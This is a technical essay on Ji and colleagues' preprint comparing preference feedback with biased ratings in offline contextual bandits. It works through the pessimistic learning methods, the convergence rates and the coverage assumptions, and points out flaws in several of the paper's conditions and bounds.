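# Ji et al. on preference feedback versus ratings in contextual bandits

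## The question and the setting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning system on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour, such as answering questions helpfully. The judgements are usually ratings or comparisons. In a rating, a person scores a single output on an absolute scale, say from 1 to 5. In a comparison, also called preference feedback, a person picks the better of two outputs for the same input. In July 2023 Xiang Ji, Huazheng Wang, Minshuo Chen, Tuo Zhao and Mengdi Wang posted a mathematical paper, *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, in which they tried to explain why training on comparisons has worked so well.

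Comparisons seem less informative than ratings. A five-point rating can carry up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, and a comparison at most one. Someone who rates two replies 4 and 2 reveals which is better and by how much. A comparison omits both the size of the gap and the overall level, so if every reply improved by the same amount, the comparisons would stay the same. Novoseller noted in a 2020 doctoral thesis, *Online Learning from Human Feedback*, that people can often state a preference more accurately than they can give a score, but that preferences are less informative and an algorithm can ask a person only a limited number of questions.

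If people gave ratings and comparisons without error and at the same cost, ratings would be the obvious choice. Any advantage of comparisons must therefore come from how people give them. People may find comparing easier, which makes the data cheaper, or they may distort comparisons less than ratings. Ji and colleagues study the second possibility.

The success they have in mind is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives a reply to a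 prompt a score predicting how much the contractors would like it. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model so that its replies scored higher on the reward model. Comparisons are used directly only in the second step, but the third depends entirely on the reward model's scores.

People preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even the version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT against GPT-3, a model trained only on the written examples, and models tuned on public language datasets, but they did not train a model on ratings. Their results therefore show that comparisons can work very well, but not whether ratings from the same 40 people would have done worse.

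Turning choices into numbers also requires an assumption about how a person's choice depends on the quality of the two replies. In *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, Zhang and Ying (2025) write that almost all RLHF algorithms treat this dependence as known, for example as a logistic curve. They consider this unrealistic given how complex human preferences are. Ji and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they changed their assumption about this dependence.

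### A bandit with two prompts and six replies

Ji and colleagues simplify the problem to an offline contextual bandit so that they can prove results about the two kinds of feedback. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses one action and receives a reward, and the episode ends. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees a context, and the best action may depend on it. "Offline" means that the learner has only a fixed dataset and cannot try actions to collect more.

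The setting fits language models fairly naturally. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat the prompt as the context and the whole reply as the action, since InstructGPT's labellers ranked replies based on the current prompt alone. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a closely related setting, which adds a penalty for departing from a reference model, as a standard mathematical formulation of RLHF.

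Suppose there are two equally common prompts, with three candidate replies to each. Every reply has a true reward r(s, a), which measures how good action a (the reply) is in context s (the prompt). The learner never observes this reward. The dataset holds 200 ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Reply | True reward | Number of ratings | Average rating | Average minus penalty |
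|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain inflation | A | 0.9 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Explain inflation | B | 0.6 | 25 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Explain inflation | C | 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Write a birthday note | D | 0.5 | 25 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Write a birthday note | E | 0.8 | 49 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Write a birthday note | F | 0.3 | 0 | none | 0 |

A policy is a rule that names a reply for each prompt, so there are nine policies here. The best one picks A and E and earns (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 on average. A learner that simply takes the highest average rating picks C and E, because the one person who rated C happened to love it. That policy earns (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.50. Its suboptimality, the expected true reward lost by using the learned policy instead of the best one, is 0.35. In symbols, with π* for the best policy, π̂ for the learned one and the average taken over contexts,

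SubOpt(π̂) = E[ r(s, π*(s)) − r(s, π̂(s)) ].

Suboptimality measures only the quality of the final choices. A learner can badly misjudge how good B and D are without increasing its suboptimality, as long as it still ranks A and E highest.

Pessimism guards against lucky scores like reply C's by lowering estimated rewards more for actions with less data. The penalty in the last column is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of ratings, which gives 0.05 for A, with a hundred ratings, and 0.5 for C, with one. Reply F has no ratings and gets the lowest possible value. A and E now win, and the suboptimality is zero.

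Lucky scores are a serious problem when there are many actions. If a poor reply has a 5% chance of a glowing first rating, then among 100 poor replies with one rating each, the chance that at least one gets a glowing rating is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Using comparisons instead of ratings does not remove this problem. Zhu and colleagues construct a bandit with only four actions in which a learner that fits rewards to comparisons and relies on the fit loses at least 0.1 on average, however much data it has. A pessimistic version of the same method improves steadily with more data. Zhu and colleagues also see a kind of pessimism in the practice of Ouyang's team, which penalised the language model for moving far from where it started. The penalty keeps the model near replies that the data covers.

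Coverage describes which context-action pairs the dataset contains, and how often. Full coverage means that every pair has some chance of appearing, so the example lacks it if F can never appear. Partial coverage requires only that the pairs the best policy uses can appear, as A and E do. Every method needs at least partial coverage. If F were the best birthday note, no method could learn that from these 200 ratings.

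The concentrability coefficient measures how thinly the data covers the pairs that the best policy uses. Each pair's ratio is how often the best policy uses it divided by its share of the data, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. The best policy uses A and E half the time each. A makes up half of the data, so its ratio is 1, but E makes up only 49/200, so its ratio is about 2. The coefficient is therefore about 2. A larger coefficient means fewer useful ratings in a dataset of the same size.

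Ji and colleagues' model leaves out generalisation, which real systems depend on. It uses a finite table of contexts and actions in which data on one reply gives no information about any other. When a neural network learns from a person's verdict on one explanation of inflation, its estimates for thousands of similar explanations also change. Zhu and colleagues partly account for this by treating the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and reply.

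### What a rate means

Theorists judge a learning method by how fast its suboptimality falls as the number n of human judgements grows. The two rates that matter most here are 1/√n, at which halving the suboptimality takes 4 times the data, and n^(-1/4), at which it takes 16 times. With a constant of 1 in front of both, reaching a suboptimality of 0.1 takes 100 judgements at the first rate and 10,000 at the second, and reaching 0.01 takes 10,000 and 100 million. In a worse case, called constant suboptimality, it stays above some fixed level however much data arrives.

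A convergence rate leaves out the constant factor, so a method with a better rate can still have the larger error at every dataset size someone can afford. For example, an error of 20/√n falls faster than 1/n^(1/4), but it is larger until n reaches 20⁴ = 160,000, nearly five times the number of prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data.

An upper bound guarantees that a method does at least this well on every problem that meets the assumptions. A lower bound of the kind that Ji and colleagues prove for ratings means that on some problem the method does at least this badly. Setting a lower bound for ratings against an upper bound for comparisons is a legitimate way to separate the two in the worst case. It doesn't show how they would perform on a typical problem, and it is only as fair as the assumptions on each side.

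Researchers are still working out how rates depend on coverage. Zhao, Kaixuan Ji (not Xiang Ji) and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, study the variant with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. To reach an error of ε, earlier analyses needed about 1/ε² samples under partial coverage (equivalent to the 1/√n rate) and about 1/ε when the data covered all policies. Zhao and colleagues showed that about 1/ε samples are enough under partial coverage. Because the penalty changes which policy is best, their result does not carry over directly to the bandit that Xiang Ji and colleagues analyse.

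### The paper and its two versions

By mid-2023 there was a good deal of theory on learning from comparisons, but most of it dealt with a different situation. In the "dueling bandit" literature, the learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees which one wins, trying to lose as little as possible along the way. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, presented at a 2023 workshop, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues also let the learner ask an expert for comparisons as it goes, and they try to keep the number of questions small. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) complained in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the existing theory concentrated on losses during learning and failed to capture most practical frameworks.

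Zhu and colleagues had proved the main result for a fixed dataset of comparisons. Under partial coverage, their pessimistic method reaches the 1/√n rate, and up to a constant no method can do better in the worst case. For a fixed dataset of scores, Rashidinejad and colleagues had shown in 2021 that pessimism finds the best policy under partial coverage, provided each score equals the true reward plus well-behaved noise. Ji and colleagues compared these two lines of work, but changed the second by making the rater biased as well as noisy, so that even the average rating is a distorted version of the true reward.

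The collaboration had roots at Princeton, where Huazheng Wang, now an assistant professor at Oregon State University, was a postdoctoral researcher with Mengdi Wang in 2021 and 2022. The paper seems never to have appeared at a conference or in a journal. Huazheng Wang's website lists it as a preprint, and the *Huazheng Wang* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, has only an arXiv entry for the paper as of its last update in March 2026.

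That entry has two versions, which reach different conclusions. In the first, dated 24 July 2023, the authors set out to establish a "provable advantage" for preferences. They proved three theorems about ratings, two of which show how badly a standard pessimistic method can do, and a fourth that gives comparisons the 1/√n rate. The theory apparently confirmed what practitioners had found, but it relied on different assumptions about the two kinds of feedback. In version 1, the person giving ratings distorts the true reward, while the person making comparisons is noisy but unbiased.

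In the second version, dated 28 October 2023, the authors added a model in which people distort the reward when they compare, just as they do when they rate, and a fifth theorem about learning from such comparisons. They concluded that preferences have no provable advantage when both kinds of feedback are equally biased and noisy. They also became more tentative in explaining the success of systems like InstructGPT, suggesting that people may compare with less bias and noise than they rate, which is a claim about human judgement that theorems about bandits cannot settle.

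The title still includes "Provable Benefits", although the authors now make those benefits conditional. In both versions, they also assume that all the feedback follows one model, as if it came from a single person or from many people with identical habits. They leave mixed groups of annotators to future work, though InstructGPT's comparisons came from a team of about 40.

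## Learning from a biased and noisy rater

Statistical models of human raters come largely from research on video and audio quality, where viewers score clips and engineers average the scores. *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019) collects the formulas that researchers use there. In one from 2014, the score that viewer i gives to clip j is the clip's true quality, plus a constant bias that belongs to the viewer, plus random noise:

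o_ij = ψ_j + Δ_i + ε_ij.

A harsh viewer has a negative Δ_i and marks every clip down by the same amount, which leaves that viewer's ranking of the clips unchanged on average. With enough viewers and clips, an analyst can also estimate the biases and subtract them. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020) do this in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, giving less weight to viewers with erratic scores.

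Ji and colleagues write the older model for a single rater and attach the bias to the context and the action:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Δ(s, a) + ε,

where r̃ is the rating. This small change matters a great deal, because the bias can now reorder the replies. Suppose the rater dislikes the style of reply A and takes off 0.4. A's true reward of 0.9 becomes an average rating of 0.5, while reply B keeps its 0.6. More ratings only make a learner surer that B is better, and no method can find the best reply unless it knows the biases. Ji and colleagues reject the model as too crude for this reason. Their objection applies to the version with action-specific biases, and much less to the original, where a viewer's bias moves every score together.

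### A rater who distorts the scale

In their replacement, the rating is a function of the true reward and of Gaussian noise ε with mean 0 and variance σ²:

r̃(s, a) = h(r(s, a), ε).

The noise no longer has to be a separate term, so a rater's scores can be noisier for good replies than for bad ones. Averaging over the noise gives the expected bias function h̄(r) = E[h(r, ε)], which maps a true reward to the rater's average rating. Ji and colleagues take true rewards to lie between 0 and R and impose three conditions.

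1. h̄ is strictly increasing and stays between 0 and R. A better reply therefore gets a better rating on average, and enough ratings of every action reveal the best one.
2. For each r, h(r, ε) is a polynomial of degree q in ε, and the ratings spread symmetrically around their average. A higher q means more frequent extreme ratings.
3. There are positive constants C₁ and C₂ such that, whenever r₁ ≥ r₂, h̄⁻¹(r₁) − h̄⁻¹(r₂) ≤ C₁ h̄⁻¹(r₁ − r₂) and h̄(r₁) − h̄(r₂) ≤ C₂ h̄(r₁ − r₂). The purpose is to keep the bias from transforming rewards too drastically.

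Their running example, for rewards between 0 and 1, is

h(r, ε) = r² + r²ε|ε|, so that h̄(r) = r².

The term ε|ε| is the square of the noise with its sign kept. This rater has extreme tastes, giving a reply worth 0.9 an average rating of 0.81, one worth 0.5 an average of 0.25, and one worth 0.1 an average of only 0.01. The standard deviation of a rating is √3 r²σ², so the ratings of good replies also vary more. Strictly, ε|ε| is not a polynomial, and no polynomial of degree 2 could meet the second condition, because its values have a maximum or minimum and so their distribution cannot be symmetric. Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing any noise with tails dominated by a degree-q polynomial.

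The model is still restrictive because the bias depends only on the true reward, so two equally good replies must get the same average rating. This excludes raters who favour long or confident replies. It also excludes a rater who scores replies about inflation 0.1 lower than equally good replies about birthdays, although this bias would be harmless because a learner only has to choose among replies to the same prompt. Ji and colleagues say their model covers every version of the older model in which the best action can be learned, but the inflation rater is a counterexample.

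### A bandit with n² actions

The learner in their first three theorems uses LCB (lower confidence bound), the pessimistic method that the birthday-note example illustrated. From the average of an action's m ratings, LCB subtracts the penalty

b_m = c_b √( V² log(SA/δ) / m ),

replaces any negative result with zero, and picks the action with the highest value in each context. Here V² is an upper bound on the variance of a rating (the learner needs it only up to a constant factor), S and A are the numbers of contexts and actions, δ is the chance of failure that the learner will accept, and c_b is a constant. The logarithm is there because a larger bandit gives more actions a chance to be lucky.

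Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) that the loss of LCB falls roughly as 1/√n when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ji and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that when ratings have heavier tails (q of at least 2), LCB can suffer a constant loss under partial coverage, with a concentrability coefficient of only 2.

The proof constructs a bandit with one context and n² actions, where n is the number of ratings. The best action receives half of the data on average, and the other half is spread evenly over the rest. With n = 10,000 there are 100 million actions, and about 5,000 ratings fall on the poor ones. The chance that no poor action gets two ratings is about 88%, so nearly all of those 5,000 ratings are the only one their action receives. LCB goes wrong if one of them is high enough to outweigh the penalty for having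 a single rating.

With the constants set to 1 and δ left out, the penalty for a single rating is √(ln 10⁸), or about 4.3 standard deviations. In the tail formula that Ji and colleagues use, the chance that a rating exceeds its mean by t standard deviations is roughly exp(−t^(2/q)). With Gaussian tails (q = 1), the chance that a rating exceeds its mean by more than the penalty is one in 100 million, and the expected number of such ratings is 0.00005. With q = 2, the chance is about 1.4% and the expected number is about 70. Even if the best action's mean rating is one standard deviation higher than the others, about 25 poor actions still beat it.

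More data makes this worse, because the bandit grows too. At a million ratings, the Gaussian figure falls to 0.0000005 and the figure for q = 2 rises to about 2,600. Ji and colleagues prove that LCB picks a poor action with probability about 0.2 or more, and that the resulting loss is proportional to R. In their running example, where the best reply is worth 0.75 and the others 0.5, each such mistake loses 0.25.

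### How far the failure reaches

The proof of Theorem 1 uses a different bandit for each n, although the theorem's wording suggests a single bandit on which LCB never improves. On any fixed bandit, LCB converges to the best policy under the same coverage assumption. For example, with 1,000 actions instead of n², each poor action would have about five ratings when n is 10,000 and about 5,000 when n is 10 million. Every action's average rating would converge and its penalty would shrink towards zero.

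A bandit with more actions than data is plausible, since a prompt has far more possible replies than anyone could rate. But a system facing that many replies has to generalise, which this model leaves out.

The failure also requires ratings that can be arbitrarily high. According to *Describing Subjective Experiment Consistency by p-Value P-P Plot* (2020), experiments on the quality that users experience typically use a 5-point scale, which caps the ratings. But a bounded scale removes the problem only if the penalty reflects the scale's range. Suppose that ratings run from 0 to 1, that the best reply always gets 0.5, and that each poor reply has a 1% chance of getting a 1 and otherwise gets a 0. The standard deviation of a poor reply's ratings is about 0.1, so a penalty based on the variance takes only 0.43 off a single rating. A poor reply that gets a 1 still scores 0.57 after the penalty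 and beats the best reply. Among 5,000 poor replies rated once each, about 50 would get a 1.

Rashidinejad and colleagues base their penalty on the range of the ratings. It would subtract about 3.8 from a single rating, so no action rated only once could win. Their bound also grows only logarithmically with the number of actions, so having n² actions for n ratings barely increases it. For a bandit with 100 million actions, 10,000 ratings and half the data on the best action, it guarantees a loss of at most 0.15 with probability 0.9998.

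For ratings without a fixed range, Ji and colleagues offer a remedy in Theorem 3. They raise the logarithm in the penalty to the power q:

b_m = c_b √( V² log^q(SA/δ) / m ).

With q = 2 and the constants again set to 1, the penalty for a single rating grows from 4.3 to 18.4 standard deviations, and the expected number of overshoots drops from 70 back to 0.00005. The penalty for the best action, which has 5,000 ratings, remains small, rising from 0.06 to 0.26 standard deviations. Ji and colleagues describe this as the case in which the learner fully knows the noise distribution, which they call unrealistic. But apart from a constant, their formula uses only the variance bound and the degree q.

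A learner can also do without q if it replaces the plain average with the median of means, which splits an action's ratings into k blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. A few extreme ratings can distort a few block averages without moving the median much. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) compares the accuracy of the two methods, assuming only that the variance is finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the plain average is at most V/√(nδ), and no much better bound holds in general. For the median of means, the bound is V√(32 ln(1/δ)/n). At δ = 10⁻⁸, the first bound is 10,000 V/√n and the second is about 24 V/√n.

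That guarantee requires about 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, which is 148 at this δ. An action with one rating cannot fill that many blocks, so a pessimistic learner gives it the lowest possible value. In the bandit of Theorem 1, only the best action would then have enough ratings to fill the blocks, so the learner would choose it. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) notes that the median of means does not need to know the variance, though a penalty based on it would.

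These tools were familiar in bandit research well before 2023. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, found that when the variance is finite, a learner that uses a robust average can achieve losses of the same order as under Gaussian-like noise. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards*, extended this kind of result to contextual bandits, with a loss that depends on the variance and only logarithmically on the range of the rewards.

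*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Jin Zhu, Runzhe Wan and colleagues, 2023) combines the median of means with pessimism to learn from fixed datasets. On several benchmarks with heavy-tailed rewards, this method scored about 1.3 to 3 times as high as the standard version of a leading algorithm. For logged contextual bandits, *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) uses an average that discounts very large values. It obtains the 1/√n rate when the weighted rewards have a bounded second moment, where each weight is the new policy's probability of choosing the logged action divided by the old policy's.

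Ji and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that the learner needs to know the shape of the noise, not just its variance. This is true of LCB with plain averages but not of learning from ratings in general, so a comparison between the two kinds of feedback should not count it against ratings.

### Bias and the speed of learning

Theorem 2 sets tails and coverage aside. The data now covers every action equally, and Ji and colleagues show that on some bandit LCB loses at least a constant times

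h̄⁻¹( √(V²/n) ).

The average of n ratings is typically off by about V/√n on the rater's scale, and h̄⁻¹ converts this error into true reward. Theorem 3 gives an upper bound of the same form under partial coverage, with an extra logarithmic factor and a factor for how thinly the data covers the best policy's actions. If h̄(r) = r², then h̄⁻¹ is a square root, and an error of 0.01 in the ratings becomes an error of 0.1 in reward. Ji and colleagues therefore get a loss of order n^(-1/4) for their running example in Corollary 2, compared with 1/√n for comparisons. This slower rate is their paper's main evidence that a biased scale slows learning.

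The conversion is right only at the bottom of the scale. Around a true reward of 0.5, r² has a slope of 1, so an error of 0.01 in the ratings corresponds to about 0.01 in reward. The third condition was supposed to make a gap anywhere on the scale comparable to a gap of the same size starting from zero, but it is so strong that it excludes r².

To see why, take two rewards x and x + t. The two halves of the condition give

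h̄(t/C₁) ≤ h̄(x + t) − h̄(x) ≤ C₂ h̄(t).

If we divide the range from 0 to R into steps of length t and add up these inequalities, the differences in the middle sum to h̄(R) − h̄(0). Let k be the average slope of h̄, which is that sum divided by R. The left-hand inequality gives h̄(t/C₁) ≤ kt, and the right-hand one gives h̄(t) ≥ kt/C₂. Substituting both bounds into the original inequalities shows that every small step of length t, wherever it starts, raises the average rating by between kt/(C₁C₂) and C₁C₂kt. If both constants are 2, the slope always stays between a quarter of its average and four times its average.

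A function with such a slope cannot flatten out at zero, so its inverse cannot turn a small error into a much larger one. For every bias that meets the third condition with fixed constants, h̄⁻¹(√(V²/n)) is proportional to V/√n. Theorem 2 therefore gives the same 1/√n rate that Ji and colleagues' Theorem 4 gives for comparisons, and bias changes only the constant factor.

This conclusion doesn't apply to the function r² only because r² violates the condition. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the average rating by 0.51² − 0.50² = 0.0101, whereas going from 0 to 0.01 raises it by 0.0001, so C₂ would have to be at least 101. With steps of 0.001 it would have to be at least 1,001, and no fixed constant is large enough for all steps. Ji and colleagues write that it is easy to check that the example meets all three conditions. But it meets only the first half of the third condition, which is the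 half their upper bound needs, and not the second half, which the proof of Theorem 2 relies on.

The error appears in the bandit Ji et al. use for Corollary 2. It has two actions, with true rewards 1/2 + σn^(-1/4) and 1/2, and they claim that LCB picks the worse one with constant probability. With n = 10,000 and σ = 1, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and the mean ratings are 0.36 and 0.25. The ratings have standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.43, so with 5,000 ratings of each action, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.011. The means are about 10 standard errors apart, so a mistake is practically impossible, and it becomes even less likely as n grows.

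The result still does not hold for this example when the two actions' rewards are closer to zero, because the noise shrinks there as fast as the scale does. Let r₁ > r₂ be the rewards and let g = r₁ − r₂. The mean ratings differ by r₁² − r₂², which is at least g·r₁, and the variance of the difference between the averages is at most 12σ⁴r₁⁴/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the worse action has the higher average with probability at most 12σ⁴/(ng²). The expected loss is g times this probability and cannot exceed g, so it is at most 3.5σ²/√n whatever the rewards are. With two actions and an even split, a learner that only compares this strongly biased rater's averages therefore already learns at the fast rate.

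### Where bias does slow learning

The slow rate does occur for a slightly different rater, one that still has h̄(r) = r² but whose ratings all have noise of variance 1, whatever the reply's quality. Suppose the two actions have true rewards 0 and 0.1, and 10,000 ratings are split evenly between them. The expected ratings are 0 and 0.01. The difference between the average ratings has a standard error of √(2/5000) = 0.02, so the expected gap of 0.01 is half a standard error, and the worse action has the higher average about 31% of the time. For an unbiased rater with the same noise, the expected gap is 0.1, or five standard errors, and the worse action has the higher average less than once in a million times.

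Cutting the chance of a mistake to 1% would take about 216,000 ratings from the biased rater and about 2,200 from the unbiased one. The bias makes the gap 10 times smaller, and offsetting that takes 100 times as much data.

This rater also produces the n^(-1/4) rate. With 100 million ratings and true rewards of 0 and 0.01, the gap is again half a standard error and the learner again errs 31% of the time. For any dataset size n, two actions with rewards 0 and n^(-1/4) are just as hard to tell apart, so the worst-case loss shrinks no faster than n^(-1/4). Corollary 2 was meant to establish this result, which holds here for a rater whom the third condition excludes.

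The same bias helps when the replies are good. For replies worth 0.9 and 1, the quadratic rater's averages are 0.81 and 1, nearly twice the true gap, which makes the better reply easier to find if the noise is constant. This rater slows learning only on prompts for which even the best available reply is poor. A rater who gives nearly full marks to any decent reply slows learning when the best replies are good. If h̄(r) = 1 − (1 − r)², replies worth 0.9 and 1 average 0.99 and 1, and 10,000 ratings with noise of variance 1 again lead to the wrong choice 31% of the time. How much bias slows learning therefore depends on whether h̄ is flat near the values of the best replies, and on whether the noise is also smaller there.

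## Learning from comparisons, with and without the same bias

In the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, the standard model of comparisons, the chance that a person prefers action a¹ to action a⁰ in context s depends only on the difference in true reward:

P(a¹ preferred to a⁰) = exp(r(s,a¹)) / [exp(r(s,a⁰)) + exp(r(s,a¹))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(s,a¹) − r(s,a⁰)])).

The last expression is a logistic curve. The three explanations of inflation, A, B and C, have true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, so A beats B 57% of the time and beats C 67% of the time. These choices are noisy but unbiased, since the better reply always wins more than half the time and equal differences in reward give equal chances of winning.

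The formula also fixes how noisy people's choices are. If rewards run from 0 to 1, it implies that people choose a perfect reply over a worthless one only 73% of the time. Zhu and colleagues mention that practitioners may divide the rewards by a "temperature", which makes choices more or less consistent, but they set it to 1, as do Ji and colleagues.

### Fitting rewards and distrusting the fit

Ji and colleagues take their learning method, pessimistic MLE (maximum likelihood estimation), from Zhu and colleagues, who designed it for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The method has four steps when applied to a table of contexts and actions.

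1. Find the table of rewards r̃ that makes the observed choices most likely. Comparisons leave the overall level open, so the learner makes the rewards sum to zero, and it keeps each one between −R and R.
2. For any other table f, take each comparison in the data and work out how far f and r̃ disagree about the gap between the two actions. The distance from f to r̃ is the root mean square of these disagreements.
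3. Keep every table whose distance from r̃ is below a tolerance, which shrinks as 1/√n.
4. Score each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of the remaining tables, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose A beats B in 57 of 100 comparisons, and C beats A in the only comparison involving C. With R = 1, the fit gives C the maximum reward of 1, A about −0.36 and B about −0.64, so a learner that maximizes the fitted reward picks C. But C's lead over A is based on a single comparison, so a reward table at a given distance from the fit can change that lead by ten times as much as A's lead over B. With a tolerance of 0.25, C's lowest plausible reward is −0.68 and A's is −0.49, so the pessimistic learner picks A.

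InstructGPT's developers split each labeller's ranking into pairs before fitting the reward model. Zhu and colleagues proved that this also works when combined with pessimism, although fitting whole rankings makes better use of a large dataset.

### What Theorem 4 guarantees

Theorem 4 adapts the main result of Zhu and colleagues to a table. If people choose according to the BTL model, the suboptimality of pessimistic MLE is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

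c₀ C† R [ √((SA + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) + √(S²A² log(n/δ) / n) ], with γ = 1 / (2 + exp(R√(SA)) + exp(−R√(SA))).

Here c₀ is a constant and C† measures coverage. On a fixed bandit, the loss therefore falls as 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ji and colleagues contrast this with their results for ratings, where LCB can fail under partial coverage and bias can slow learning. They attribute the difference to the BTL model, which has no bias and only mild noise.

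The constants make the guarantee much weaker than one would expect from its rate. γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward gap of R√(SA). Where the curve is nearly flat, a large difference in reward barely changes people's choices, so the learner needs many comparisons to detect it. With 100 context-action pairs and R = 1, the gap in the formula is 10 and γ is about 1/22,000. Even if c₀ and C† equal 1, the bound stays above 1, the largest possible loss, until n reaches about 5 × 10¹⁰.

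A sharper analysis should avoid most of this. The factor √(SA) comes from bounding the length of the whole vector of rewards, but no two rewards in the fitted table can differ by more than 2R. With a gap of 2 instead of 10, the term containing γ drops below 1 at about 9,000 comparisons, and the other term at about 150,000.

Theorem 4 also gives no useful guarantee for the bandit with n² actions on which LCB fails. That bandit has SA = n², so the bound grows with n and always exceeds the largest possible loss. Ji et al. therefore give no problem on which Theorem 1 shows that LCB fails and Theorem 4 shows that pessimistic MLE succeeds.

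Comparisons also don't remove what makes that bandit hard. Suppose the best reply, worth 0.75, is compared once with each of 10,000 poor replies worth 0.5. A poor reply wins 44% of the time, so about 4,400 of them win their only comparison and end up with a perfect record.

The coverage constant has a more basic problem. Its definition is

(C†)² = sup over v of [Σ d\*(s,a) v(s,a)]² / Σ d(s,a⁰,a¹) [v(s,a⁰) − v(s,a¹)]²,

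where d\* is how often the best policy uses a pair and d is how often the data contains a comparison. The table v, with entries between −1 and 1 that sum to zero, stands for a possible error in the estimated rewards. The numerator measures how much this error changes the estimated value of the best policy, and the denominator how much it changes the gaps that people's choices reveal.

In an example with two contexts of probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, v is +1 for every action in the first and −1 for every action in the second. The numerator of C† is (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16. The denominator is 0 because people compare actions only within a context, where the error cancels. C† is then infinite, and the theorem as written covers several contexts only if they are all equally likely.

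Even with one context, C† is infinite if the data includes comparisons of A with B but none involving C. The error v = (½, ½, −1) then gives a numerator of ¼ and a denominator of 0. For C† to be finite, comparisons must connect every action to the best one, directly or through a chain. This is a form of full coverage, although Ji and colleagues describe their assumption as essentially covering the pairs that the best policy uses.

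Both problems come from the bound, not the underlying idea. Adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't affect any choice between them, so the analysis can measure rewards relative to a separate reference reply for each prompt. If the comparisons connect that reference reply to the best one, replies outside the data do no harm either. The original theorem of Zhu and colleagues allows this because it lets the learner subtract any reference vector from the features. A suitable vector is the average of the reference replies' features, weighted by how common each prompt is.

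### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, reach a similar rate with a different method. Their interface lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs numerical rewards, learn from comparisons. The interface keeps a set of plausible reward functions and one fixed reference outcome. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new outcome, the interface checks whether the plausible functions all give roughly the same advantage over the reference. If they do, it returns that advantage. Otherwise, it collects many human comparisons of the two outcomes, converts the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the logistic curve, and discards the functions that do not fit that difference.

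The algorithm needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with true rewards. For a one-step problem with a finite table, it needs about S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons, where ε is the acceptable loss and α is the smallest slope of the curve over the possible reward gaps. The loss again shrinks at the 1/√n rate. The algorithm has to choose its comparisons as it learns, so it cannot run on a fixed dataset.

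Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is little or no harder than learning from rewards. They use accurate rewards as the benchmark, so their result does not show that comparisons have an advantage over them.

Their construction also shows that assuming the BTL model, with rewards between 0 and 1, means assuming an almost undistorted rating scale. Comparing a reply with a fixed reference amounts to rating it "better" or "worse" on a two-point scale. Under the BTL model, the average rating of a reply with reward r is 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r₀))), where r₀ is the reference's reward. This is an expected bias function like h̄, and its slope stays between 0.197 and 0.25 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

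### The same bias on both sides

In the second version of their paper, Ji and colleagues drop this advantage. Their biased BTL model replaces each true reward with the rater's average rating of that action:

P(a¹ preferred to a⁰) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[h̄(r(s,a¹)) − h̄(r(s,a⁰))])).

Theorem 5 compares learning from ratings with learning from comparisons in a bandit with one context and two actions. The same h̄ distorts both kinds of feedback, and each action gets half of the ratings. According to the theorem, finding the better action with probability 1 − δ always takes fewer than 0.25σ² times as many ratings as comparisons, where σ² bounds the variance of a rating. Learning from ratings would then take fewer labels than learning from comparisons whenever σ² is at most 4.

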